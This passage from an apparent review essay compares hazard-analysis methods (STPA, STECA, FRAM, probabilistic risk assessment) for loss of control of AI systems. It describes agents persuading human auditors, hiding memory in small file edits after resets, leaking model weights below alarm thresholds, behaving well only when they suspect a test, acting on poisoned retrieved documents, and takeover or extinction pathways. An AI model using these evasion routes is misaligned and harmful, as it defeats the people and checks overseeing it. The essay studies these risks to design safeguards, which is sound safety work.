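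The larger difficulty is that FRAM is meant to model work as people actually do it. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, for example, models the care of surgical wounds from 28 observations. Carlucci and colleagues had only companies' descriptions of their own procedures. They acknowledge that they modelled work as imagined, and that FRAM assumes good faith, so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

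They also had to change one of the method's assumptions. By default, FRAM treats technology as stable and people as variable, but a coding agent varies as much as a person and works at machine speed. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for such agents. This may be unnecessary, because Hollnagel describes the stability of technology as a default that analysts can set aside, and he mentions software that nobody fully understands as a reason to do so.

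### What each method added

Only STECA showed that public documents leave important duties unassigned. STPA produced specific commands in specific circumstances, which engineers can turn into requirements most directly. FRAM added the loop through the codebase and the tendency of several safeguards to weaken together. The STPA and FRAM findings overlap somewhat, since the STPA list includes staff who become used to warning signs and staff who trust the agent too much, both part of the drift that FRAM describes.

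The researchers recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can draw on the one before. For practical reasons, they ran the three in parallel, and the results are not always consistent. In the STPA, the oversight team can replace the agent's output with a trusted model's, but in the STECA, nobody has the authority to fall back to a weaker trusted model. If the researchers had done the STECA first, they might have asked in the STPA what happens when two managers each expect the other to order the fallback.

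Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods found problems that tests of the model alone would have missed. This is true, but tests of a model's abilities could hardly reveal who maintains a company's access policy. An ordinary internal audit would be a more demanding comparison, since auditors routinely ask who owns a policy and who approved each exception. Such an audit would probably be more likely to find the missing owners than the problems with reviewers and the codebase.

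### What companies should disclose

The researchers want regulators to ask for two kinds of information. One kind is structural: who holds each kind of authority, which controls exist and what feedback they get. A company could provide this by describing its arrangements in enough detail. California and the EU already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the STECA suggests that the published frameworks leave out much of this information.

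Information about operations has to be periodic, because a control that works in January may have weakened by June. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at these figures:

- how much of the agent's activity the monitors cover
- how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention
- how many changes the agent proposes compared with how many the reviewers can handle
- how well reviewers do on a sample of changes
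- how many exceptions to permissions and sandboxes exist, and how old they are

The age of the exceptions is a particularly good measure because it is easy to collect, and a long list of old exceptions is direct evidence that nobody is maintaining the policy. The ratio of changes to reviewers is harder to interpret because a company could improve it by approving changes faster and less carefully, so an auditor would need to read it together with the sample of reviews.

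Some of these figures would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only aggregated or redacted versions and give the full data confidentially to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor. California's confidential summaries are a partial precedent, but they cover the results of risk assessments, not the condition of each safeguard. They also go to an emergency-services office, which may lack the staff to question them.

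### Why the study ranks nothing

Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards, unsafe control actions or patterns. Ranking them by severity and likelihood requires records of how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, and neither is public. They argue that estimates made without this information would look more precise than they are, and they rejected numerical models of loss of control for much the same reasons. They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who can consult its incident history and its monitoring and review records.

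This is sensible for probabilities, but it leaves a safety team with eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions, 35 types of scenario and four patterns, and no indication of where to start. The team could rank them roughly without estimating frequencies by asking, for each unsafe control action, whether the company can undo the result and whether a second safeguard would catch the problem. For example, an engineer can delete code that an agent writes after its task is cancelled, but nobody can recall a model once it has left the company.

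## Pathway models from lost control to large-scale harm

The STPA studies of AI companies end their analysis at the point where a model leaves the company, and they exclude losses to society. A few researchers have tried to describe what could happen next, up to the point where large numbers of people die or lose their independence. Some trace chains of events from an AI's abilities to a catastrophe. Others extend the control structure to include governments, courts and the public.

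### Six risks and seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers mostly discuss extinction in vague terms and describe few concrete steps that lead to it from existing systems. The paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Leading AI companies already test their models for abilities related to the first three. Chin added the others because they arise in different ways.

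The paper describes each risk along seven dimensions. For the two kinds of loss of control, the answers are:

| Dimension | Question | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Variable | No |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Variable in the text, succeeding in the summary |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | AI | Variable |
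| Polarity | Is one agent responsible, or several that interact? | One | Several |
| Linearity | Do causes follow one another in a line? | Yes | No |
| Reach | Does the harm spread to outsiders? | No | No |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect? | Yes | Variable in the text, yes in the summary |

Chin uses the answers to suggest safeguards, such as traditional risk-management techniques for linear risks and STPA for non-linear ones. This is helpful because the two kinds of loss of control differ on at least four dimensions. Some of the answers are doubtful, however. The sudden path ends in human extinction, which would harm outsiders, including people who have never used AI.

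### A path to extinction, step by step

For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one example. Chin uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, which differs from its meaning in STPA. The source is usually an AI's capability, which people may want for good reasons.

The example of sudden loss comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that the AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin doesn't grade the steps by evidence, but the evidence for them is uneven:

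| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers build a superintelligent AI | Assumed. Companies already use AI extensively in their own research, but this doesn't establish that the research will produce superintelligence |
| The AI is misaligned | Partly documented. A misaligned goal contributed to the Hugging Face breach, but a goal that leads an AI to kill everyone is assumed |
| Developers deploy it | Documented for weaker models, assumed for this one |
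| The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Assumed. Chin cites conflicting studies on how much language models help people make such weapons, which is a different question from whether an AI could make them by itself |
| Humanity dies out | Assumed, without precedent |

The fourth step leaves out the most detail. The AI would need a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to make a pathogen, and factories to build drones. Somebody might notice or refuse at each of these points, but the path doesn't include these points, so a reader can't tell which safeguard would interrupt it. Chin therefore puts most safeguards before the AI exists, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

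Chin acknowledges that some readers will find the fictional path unrealistic, and explains that better ones are scarce because people who worry about a sudden takeover rarely describe how a superintelligence would kill anyone. They usually argue that it would seek power whatever its goals were, so they concentrate on preventing or aligning it. That may be a sensible priority, but it leaves engineers with nothing to check after deployment.

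The paper's historical comparison has the same gap. In 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected government and began 17 years of dictatorship. The coup shows that a state can lose control quickly and struggle to regain it. But the soldiers already had weapons, bases and a chain of command, while an AI would have to acquire the equivalent.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers the earlier steps in more detail. It concerns an AI that helps build its successors and passes its misalignment on to them. The map applies under three conditions: the developer uses the AI for research, the AI is highly capable, and it schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. Developers have publicly confirmed the first condition. The third is an assumption that is hard to test because a scheming AI tries to hide its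 intentions. Apollo doesn't assume that the AI can do everything perfectly or undetected, so safeguards could still work. But the map ends when control is lost, so it doesn't cover the missing laboratory or factory.

### The gradual path

Chin bases the example of gradual loss on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. In this example, AI becomes good at many tasks, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities, and humans lose their autonomy. The first two steps are happening. The others depend on what governments do, since people without jobs can still vote and receive pensions or benefits.

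Here, Chin puts most safeguards after the hazard, because hardly anyone wants to make AI less useful. For the same reason, an STPA analyst would replace the hazard "AI has general capabilities", which many people want, with "large numbers of people have neither paid work nor another means of support". Nobody wants that state, and a government can measure it and act on it.

Chin compares gradual loss of control to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares. The crash and recovery took less than half an hour, but traders had spent years automating the market. The comparison fits the idea that weaknesses accumulate until something exposes them, but it fits Chin's flowchart less well, because there job losses mount without a crash.

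Chin concedes that the paper gives only one scenario for each risk and no estimates of likelihood or severity.

### How assessors can search for other paths

A method for finding less familiar paths comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a technique that nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. Their version begins with a list of the AI system's characteristics, which they call aspects, in four categories:

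- **Capabilities:** what the AI can do, such as plan or write code.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it has information about, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet.
- **Impact domains:** where harm could occur, such as people's bodies, public institutions or ecosystems.

Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Salmon and colleagues used nearly the reverse method on their imagined aircraft, with the analyst supposing that part of the system had failed.

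Assessors also ask whether harm could come from competence, incompetence or both. An AI might plan very well but misjudge the side effects of its plan, and testing only its planning or only its judgment of side effects could miss the danger. Finally, they look for factors that are dangerous in combination. An AI with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could plan attacks that it couldn't plan if it lacked any of the three.

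The next task is to connect an aspect of the AI to a harm. A complete path has six elements, which Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate with an AI that looks up information in a collection of documents:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The AI can add outside documents to its collection |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The AI processes the document and adds it to the collection |
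| Propagation | The AI retrieves the instructions during routine work and acts on them |
| Hazard near the harm | The AI sends confidential data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can follow this path forwards from the AI or backwards from the harm. They can also use Barrett and colleagues' table of causes in both directions, but the table ends at a violated safety constraint, while this path continues to the people harmed.

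The example is convincing partly because it is small. An engineer could interrupt it by screening new documents or blocking outgoing data. The paper's societal examples are much less detailed. One goes from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a security flaw, disrupted infrastructure, and finally "societal harm". Wisakanto and colleagues accept this weakness because they deliberately favour breadth and would rather give a mediocre answer to the right question than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

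However, one of the possible intermediate steps on their list would improve Chin's account of the path to extinction. In this step, a laboratory makes a new DNA sequence from an AI's specifications without a safety review. The laboratory is then a controller between the AI and the weapon, and an analyst could list filling an order for a dangerous sequence as its unsafe control action. The remedy is to screen orders, which would help whether the customer was an escaped AI or a human terrorist.

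Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors a spreadsheet with examples of harm at each level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Assessors must record their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Apollo Research describes its three grades, also ties severity to an outside standard. Its lowest grade, deviation, covers events too small or brief to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Such reference points make it harder for two assessors to use "catastrophic" for very different amounts of damage.

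When the paper appeared, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. Experts in other high-risk fields had reviewed the framework and liked that it breaks complicated scenarios into parts. They also asked for practice exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Their approval is evidence that the method is understandable, but not that it finds the right paths.

### A map of what people disagree about

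*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the hypotheses behind arguments about AI catastrophe, such as whether AI will improve suddenly and whether it will develop goals of its own. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and the project's software can combine it with probability estimates.

In *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, a post about the map's outcomes, the project's members separate two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, one AI project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition, and its aims are disastrous for everyone else. In the second, which they call loss of control, nobody gains such an advantage, but AI systems gradually acquire influence across society. The second has three forms:

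| Outcome | Requires misaligned AI? | Probably requires dependence on AI? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Yes | Yes | AIs pursue measurable goals that differ badly from what people want |
| Correlated automation failure | Yes | Yes | AIs seek influence and together take power |
| Extreme Moloch | No | No | Competition between people destroys most of what they value |

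The last outcome matters for hazard analysis because every AI in it may do exactly what its user asks, so an analyst who looked only for AIs that disobey would miss it.

The map also includes a way to take over without violence. In the model, a project that grows to produce more than half of the world's output counts as having taken over most of the world. Suppose that a project starts with 0.1 per cent of the world economy and doubles in size every month while the rest stays the same. After ten months it will be 1,024 times as large and produce just over half of the world's output. A three-month lead over a rival growing as fast would be too short. Members of the modelling project regard outproducing the rest of the world as an upper limit on the advantage needed, because people have often gained power through manipulation before they had the resources. Napoleon, for example, built his Grande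 Armée while he was already taking over Europe.

The model stops at "points of no return", because a catastrophe could unfold in too many ways to model in detail. So it doesn't cover how an AI would turn influence into deaths either. The project's members also acknowledge that the model makes outcomes too clear-cut and ignores recovery from a temporary loss of control. Leaving out recovery is a serious limitation for anyone designing safeguards. People stopped the Hugging Face breach, and a model without recovery can't help them work out how to stop the next breach sooner.

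### Control loops that include society

The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, written by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute and named after Leveson's book, extends the control structure beyond the company. An agent and its user are at the bottom. Above them are the teams that develop, deploy and monitor the agent, then company leaders, and then society, including regulators, courts and insurers.

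At every level, a controller's information, understanding, decisions or means of acting can fail. False logs stop a company from observing its agent. A regulator may have too few staff to understand a new model, or may make bad decisions because of lobbying. If an agent copies itself to outside machines, the company's monitoring doesn't reach the copies, and switching off the original doesn't stop them.

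AI arguably differs from most technologies because it can affect any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. This can produce vicious cycles. Suppose a company replaces half of its researchers with agents. Fewer people are left who might notice a problem and report it. The regulator hears nothing alarming and lets the company automate more of its research, which leaves even fewer people. This cycle doesn't require any single step to be a disaster or the agents to scheme.

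The essay offers a starting point for an STPA analysis rather than a full one, and the writer calls the diagram "ridiculously simplified". An analyst could continue by identifying unsafe control actions, such as the regulator not restricting a model after it has caused a serious incident. A likely cause is bad feedback, since the regulator depends on the company for its information. One remedy would be to let outside security researchers and the company's customers report incidents directly to the regulator.

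A chain of events can include one round of the company's automation, but it can't easily show how each round makes the next more likely. Wisakanto and colleagues partly solve this with "propagation operators", which describe how harm accumulates or spreads between steps. In one of their examples, hospitals adopt similar diagnostic programs with the same bias, and doctors then adapt their practice to the programs. The operators make the chain more realistic, but the assessor has to think of the feedback and add it, whereas a control diagram includes feedback from the start.

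But control diagrams don't show how strong the feedback is. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* explains why that strength could decide whether people keep control. People use AI to help them monitor AI, and the help is reliable only if they catch the helpers' own misbehaviour. Suppose that overseers who catch 90 per cent of misbehaviour get good help and catch 95 per cent in the next generation of models, while those who catch 60 per cent get poor help and catch 40 per cent. The first group keeps improving and the second loses control, although both have the same diagram. EleutherAI therefore models the race between oversight and evasion mathematically.

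| | Chain of events | Control loops |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss | Fits poorly unless the analyst can divide it into distinct steps | Can include oversight that weakens without any single event |
| Feedback | The analyst has to add it | Part of every diagram, but without its strength |
| Points of intervention | Any step, including those far from the AI, such as an order for DNA | Any controller's information, understanding, decisions or means of acting |
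| Usual omission | Who has the authority to interrupt a step | How people come to harm after control is lost |

An analyst could use both a chain of events to identify the laboratory as a necessary step and a control structure to determine who makes the laboratory screen its orders.

### Whether to put probabilities on the paths

Carlucci and colleagues considered a numerical model before they chose their three methods. Such a model divides a scenario into steps, assigns each a probability and combines the results. SaferAI, a research organisation, has done this for criminals who use AI in cyber-attacks. There, researchers have a standard list of the stages of an attack and decades of data on real attackers. For loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues argue that every part of the procedure fails:

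- Researchers have no agreed way to divide the path into steps.
- No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no historical rate.
- Tests of propensity, meaning what an AI tends to do rather than what it can do, are too immature to supply the numbers.

The third objection is the strongest. Researchers could agree on a set of steps, and engineers sometimes estimate the risk of an unprecedented accident from the failure rates of known parts. But a path in which an AI works against its overseers depends on the AI's tendencies, which tests may not reveal because an AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

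SaferAI researchers Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates can't help anyone weigh risks, costs and benefits. A government that can fund either DNA screening or better incident reporting, for example, has to compare the two. They are equally critical of estimates without scenarios. A model's score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate and doesn't indicate how much harm will follow. They also find that published scenarios usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

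The two sides are closer than they seem. One of Carlucci's co-authors works at SaferAI, and Touzet and colleagues accept descriptive ratings where numbers aren't feasible. They also found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. STPA can provide such requirements.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence of a new kind of harm means ignoring it until it happens. In their method, the assessor estimates how likely each step is if the earlier steps have occurred, then multiplies the estimates. They try to avoid false precision by using nine broad bands of likelihood, from roughly even odds down to less than one in a trillion.

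Multiplying the probability ranges for each step produces a much wider range for the whole path. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the path has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. A government might act on the first figure and ignore the second. The method also deliberately biases estimates upward, because the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. This guards against complacency, but it could direct money to the risks with the most pessimistic assessors.

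Practitioners are unsure whether estimating each step separately is worth the effort. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites research from the 1980s and 1990s in which this approach produced better judgements than a single overall estimate, but it suggests that some of the gain probably disappears when a simple model combines the estimates.

Some decisions don't need a precise risk estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national-security priority. Someone who accepts that threshold needs to know only whether the risk reaches it, though the three-step example shows that even this can be hard to establish.

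The estimates are most useful for individual steps that people can test. For example, a government could send laboratories harmless orders designed to resemble dangerous ones and count how many they fill. If the laboratories filled 30 out of 100, the government would have a reason to improve screening, even without a credible estimate of the chance that an escaped AI would ever place such an order.

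## How complete and reliable the analyses are

Test orders can show a government how well laboratories screen their customers, but not whether laboratories were the right place to look or which other steps the analyst missed. The same doubt applies to all the published analyses, because a list of hazards doesn't show what is missing from it. Most of the evidence on how well STPA works comes from outside AI safety, and much of that comes from Google.

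### Google's experience with STPA

The pilot study that Mylius cites as practical evidence for STPA comes from a 2021 document by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas. The study estimates that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate was made in hindsight, and it assumes that staff reading the results in advance would have recognised the defects that mattered and fixed them in time.

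A later example from Google Maps avoids this problem because the engineers did the analysis while the system was still a design. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a program that keeps road closures up to date. An outside organisation periodically supplies a list of closed roads. The program compares each new list with the previous one and sends Google Maps only the differences. Suppose the instruction to add a closure on 25th Street gets lost. The next list still includes the street, so the program finds no difference and never resends the instruction. The map continues to show the street as open.

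Every component in this example does what its designers intended. The program's process model is wrong because it assumes that the map matches the last list, and the program gets no feedback from the map to correct that assumption. Mylius's memory reset has the same flaw. Klein and colleagues estimate that finding the Maps flaw took 26 hours of engineers' time, compared with months if it had been discovered in use.

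*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) describes an actual outage. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) One of Google's programs reduces a service's share of computing power when the service isn't using all of it. In 2021, this program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a cut. The cut was due to take effect only after several weeks, so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but the system didn't alert anyone that it was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

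Both faults were in the feedback, and Google's engineers report that feedback is often less well understood than commands. The AI studies also repeatedly find late alerts and unread reports. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because STPA makes analysts examine feedback they might otherwise take for granted.

The engineers say they have found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some weeks of work. That total doesn't show how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many outages the analysed services had anyway. Comparing those services with similar, unanalysed ones would give a better measure. The people reporting the results also have a stake in the method. Klein's colleagues include Holthaus, who teaches STPA at Google, and Barroso, who has applied such methods for five years.

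Google's record is good evidence that STPA finds design flaws in complicated software. It is weaker evidence that STPA can find the hazards that lead to loss of control of an AI system, because none of the programs in these examples was trying to mislead the engineers.

### Comparisons with other methods

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) is a more direct test. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students took tutorials in fault trees, FMEA and STPA, then used the techniques to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. The students also found STPA easier to apply than FMEA, but saw no such difference between STPA and fault trees.

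STPA also took the longest, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time. An experiment that gave every group the same number of hours would separate the effect of the method from the effect of time. The result may also not apply to professionals, and the researchers planned to repeat the study with safety experts in industry.

Thomas reports more striking results from industrial trials. Analysts using his scenario method found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification, and safety deficiencies in nuclear plants that the licensing process had missed. But in such cases the STPA team worked after another team had finished. Mylius had the same advantage when he analysed a published safety case. A second team might have found something with any method, so a fair trial would also include systems that the STPA team analysed first.

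This evidence gives a company more reason to add STPA to its existing methods than to replace them. A company that already holds expert workshops can expect to find something new with STPA, but it has less reason to expect that STPA alone would uncover everything the workshops did.

### Whether two analysts would agree

A hazard analysis is repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply it to the same system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes one way to test this, in which several analysts work independently and then compare the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios they identified. The study doesn't carry out the test, but it notes that analysts with different perspectives will draw different control structures, which affects every later step of the analysis.

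Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would "plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets". They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to audit, not to eliminate them. This is a fair defence if somebody does the audit. For example, a reader can see from their tables that the analysis has no command to restart an agent, and can ask what would happen if someone restarted it too soon.

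Two of the AI studies allow a rough comparison, because both concern an agent that writes code inside an AI company:

| | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 14 entities | Three controllers |
| Losses | Six | Six, of which four match Mylius's |
| Hazards | 18 | Eight |
| Control actions | At least 24 | Seven |
| Causes given for a late shutdown | Commercial pressure, lack of authority, misjudged risk | Slow decisions, warnings that are late, lost or buried |

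Both studies identified the late shutdown, which is encouraging, but they gave largely different causes for it. A company that relied on one study would have missed most of what the other found. The comparison is far from a proper test, because the two companies had different safeguards and Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's paper.

A proper test could also estimate how many causes of accidents both analysts missed, with the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one analyst finds *a* causes, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

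Little overlap between the analysts' findings suggests that many causes are still missing. Suppose they find 20 and 18 causes, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30, and together they have found 26, so about four are missing. If they have only six in common, the estimate rises to 60, and they have found 32, so about 28 are missing.

The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If the same person trained both analysts, they will tend to look in the same places, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

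The people who did the research on loss of control are closely connected. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the general table of causes and the study of three methods, and Mylius advised the group that wrote the table. Thomas and Elif Ayvali both reviewed Mylius's paper. Thomas also helped to write the handbook and Google's pilot study, and Barrett and colleagues cite an essay by Ayvali as a demonstration of STPA. These connections are not improper in a small field, and the advice probably improved the papers. But agreement between the papers should count as agreement among people who share ideas, not as independent replication.

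Researchers have some ways to make the results more consistent. Thomas says his four classes of scenario make an analysis depend less on who does it. That is plausible for step four, but the classes can't correct a control structure that leaves out an important person. The study of self-adaptive systems, which are programs that adjust themselves as conditions change, provides a standard control structure for the earlier step, with instructions for fitting it to a particular system. It also sets a minimum list of unsafe control actions and causes to consider. When the researchers followed the instructions, they often had to return to their source material to confirm details.

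Mylius suggests that AI companies agree on common definitions, boundaries and control actions for coding agents, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would make analyses easier to compare, but any omission in the standard diagram would carry over into every company's analysis, so each company would still need someone to check what the standard had left out.

### What language models do to coverage

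Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. Thomas thinks the formal structure of his scenarios could allow similar proofs about coverage in step four. But a proof that every cause fits a category doesn't show that the analyst has thought of every cause.

Language models are good at filling such tables. Carlucci and colleagues used one for all 88 combinations of unsafe control action and scenario class, a repetitive task in which a human analyst might lose focus. However, the average of roughly three scenarios per combination is a reason for caution, because a command to shut down an agent may fail in a dozen ways while another command has only one plausible cause of failure. If the instructions ask for a few scenarios each time, the model will tend to supply a few, whether or not the system has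 more.

Researchers have been testing this use of language models for several years. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a model helped identify unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for a simple water heater. Two people experienced in STPA judged its answers so that the researchers could see what share were useful and correct, and whether quality fell as the system became more complicated. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) builds a language model into the STPA procedure.

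The share of a model's answers that are useful doesn't show how many causes it missed. A model could list ten correct causes and miss an eleventh that leads to an accident. To measure what the model misses, researchers would need a system whose faults they already know. They could take an old design with a record of accidents, give the model only the information available before those accidents, and count how many of their causes it predicts. They would also have to make sure that the accident reports weren't in its training data.

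If ten companies ask the same model for causes, their lists will resemble one another, and the agreement may be mistaken for evidence that the lists are complete. In the fish calculation, the large overlap would make the estimate too low. Mylius reports that Graydon and Lehman recommend treating language models' safety arguments as experimental until further research has validated them, though he expects newer reasoning models to be more reliable. It is sensible for people to make their own list before they see the model's, so that its suggestions add to their thinking instead of replacing it.

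### Whether the methods can represent deception

In STPA, deception appears as bad feedback, which gives a controller a false process model. In one case that Mylius develops in detail, the software that routes the agent's work sends a suspicious piece of code to a human auditor. The agent has persuaded the auditor that the code is trustworthy, so the auditor approves it, and malicious code enters the company's systems.

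For this to happen, the auditor must be open to persuasion and the agent must be able to contact them. Mylius adds that the company doesn't rotate its auditors, so the agent can build a relationship with one person, and that nobody checks the auditor's decisions. The company could therefore keep the agent's messages from the auditor, change auditors often and have a second person review some approvals. The second reviewer shouldn't read the agent's explanation either, because the same argument may persuade both.

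His other example concerns the memory reset. The agent stores information for its next task by making small changes to files that it has permission to edit. The reset works perfectly, and a check would confirm that the agent's memory is empty, but the information is still in the files. The automated code review doesn't look for patterns of small, frequent changes. The designers' process model is wrong because they assumed that the agent would use files only for its work.

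These examples show that STPA can represent a deceptive AI and produce useful requirements. It is less clear whether an analyst can know when the list of deceptions is long enough. For the Mars lander, specialists could work out what might shake the footpads in mid-air by going through the mechanical events of the descent, and a filter for brief signals would keep working because vibration doesn't change in response to a filter. But an agent trying to mislead its overseers may switch methods when one stops working.

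An analyst can correctly enter "The monitor receives misleading feedback from the agent" in the table. This entry covers false explanations, forbidden changes split into harmless-looking pieces, deliberately poor test results, and methods nobody has thought of. It is complete in that sense, but engineers can't design a safeguard from it because it doesn't narrow down what the agent might do.

The analyst can set some limits by looking at what the agent can access instead of what it intends. She can check whether the agent could alter each source of feedback. A coding agent writes its own explanations and may be able to edit its logs, but it might have no access to the equipment that measures how much data leaves the company. She could then require that overseers have at least one source of feedback for every safety constraint that the agent can't change.

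Some safeguards don't depend on honest feedback. If a model takes up one terabyte and the network equipment lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the company, stealing the whole model over that connection would take about 1,000 days, even if the agent deceived its monitor. This limit holds only if the agent can't change the settings or find another route, but whether it can do either is a narrower question than whether it is trustworthy.

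Even accurate feedback can mislead, however. An agent could send data slowly enough to avoid triggering an alarm, and the equipment would still report the amount correctly. Barrett and colleagues hope that a diagram might reveal an uncontrollable AI, but this has the same difficulty, since the analyst has to know or guess which parts of the diagrammed system the AI can defeat.

FRAM is less suitable for this purpose because it assumes good faith and has analysts check for outputs that are late or imprecise. A deceptive report may be on time, precise and well written, so an analyst following the method would see nothing unusual about it, even though it was the most dangerous output in the system.

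### Test awareness as a source of bad feedback

STPA doesn't estimate how likely deception is, so a company has to look elsewhere for evidence of this, usually in tests of the AI model. Mylius expects test results to inform the process models in an STPA. This works only if the AI model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

Barrett and colleagues' table includes an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A worst-case calculation shows how far this could distort test results. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, it will take the action in 10 per cent of the remaining 4 per cent. The company will see about four violations in 1,000 tests, compared with 100 in 1,000 real tasks.

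The calculation assumes that the agent never suspects a test during real work. If it were just as suspicious there, it would hold back equally in both settings, and the test results would be accurate. The error therefore depends on how much more often the agent suspects a test during tests than during real work. Evaluators could reduce this difference by building tests from records of real tasks, and they could measure it by checking how often the agent voices the same suspicion in ordinary use.

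In STPA terms, the test is a sensor whose reading may change because someone is taking a measurement. An analyst can quickly add this to the list of loss scenarios, but measuring the size of the error requires experiments, which a deceptive model might also distort.

### What outside inspections could test

Outside inspectors could provide another check on the analyses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review assesses a company's own claims, but an inspector could check the predictions of STPA researchers at the same time.

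Some of the predictions would test the analyses better than others. Most security engineers would predict gaps in a new monitoring system without drawing a control structure. If someone would have given that prediction a 90 per cent chance anyway, its success can favour a theory that was certain of it by a factor of only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). For a prediction given a 20 per cent chance, the factor could be five. The AI studies contain some more specific predictions, for instance that a company may have nobody with clear authority to restrict a model in an emergency. An inspector could test this prediction by asking each company who has that authority.

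A single inspection couldn't confirm the four patterns of gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe, because it takes at least two inspections to show that a safeguard has weakened. Inspectors could find out whether drift occurs by measuring the same things each year, such as how much activity the monitors cover and how long an intervention takes.

### Who uses STPA for frontier AI

STPA for frontier AI still appears to be confined mainly to research papers. In 2025, Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. He contrasts these frameworks with the International Organization for Standardization's risk management guidelines, which call for companies to identify risks systematically. A company could follow those guidelines using STPA or another structured method.

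Google's engineers use STPA to make sure that its maps show road closures, but its AI laboratory's safety framework described no comparable procedure. Other Google staff have used STPA on a programme that teaches employees about generative AI. According to *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about 50 hours on that analysis over four months, and considered the results accurate but not exhaustive. A small STPA can therefore require little staff time, although this one covered a programme that trains people rather than AI models.

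In 2024, risk modellers at the UK's AI Security Institute started some of their work on loss of control from one of Leveson's generic diagrams. They used STAMP's way of thinking but did not adopt the full procedure.

Carlucci and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists. They report that IEC 63187, a technology-neutral standard in development that takes a modern approach to risk, is not seen as fully addressing the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. A regulator who wanted to require STPA would therefore have no established standard to refer to.

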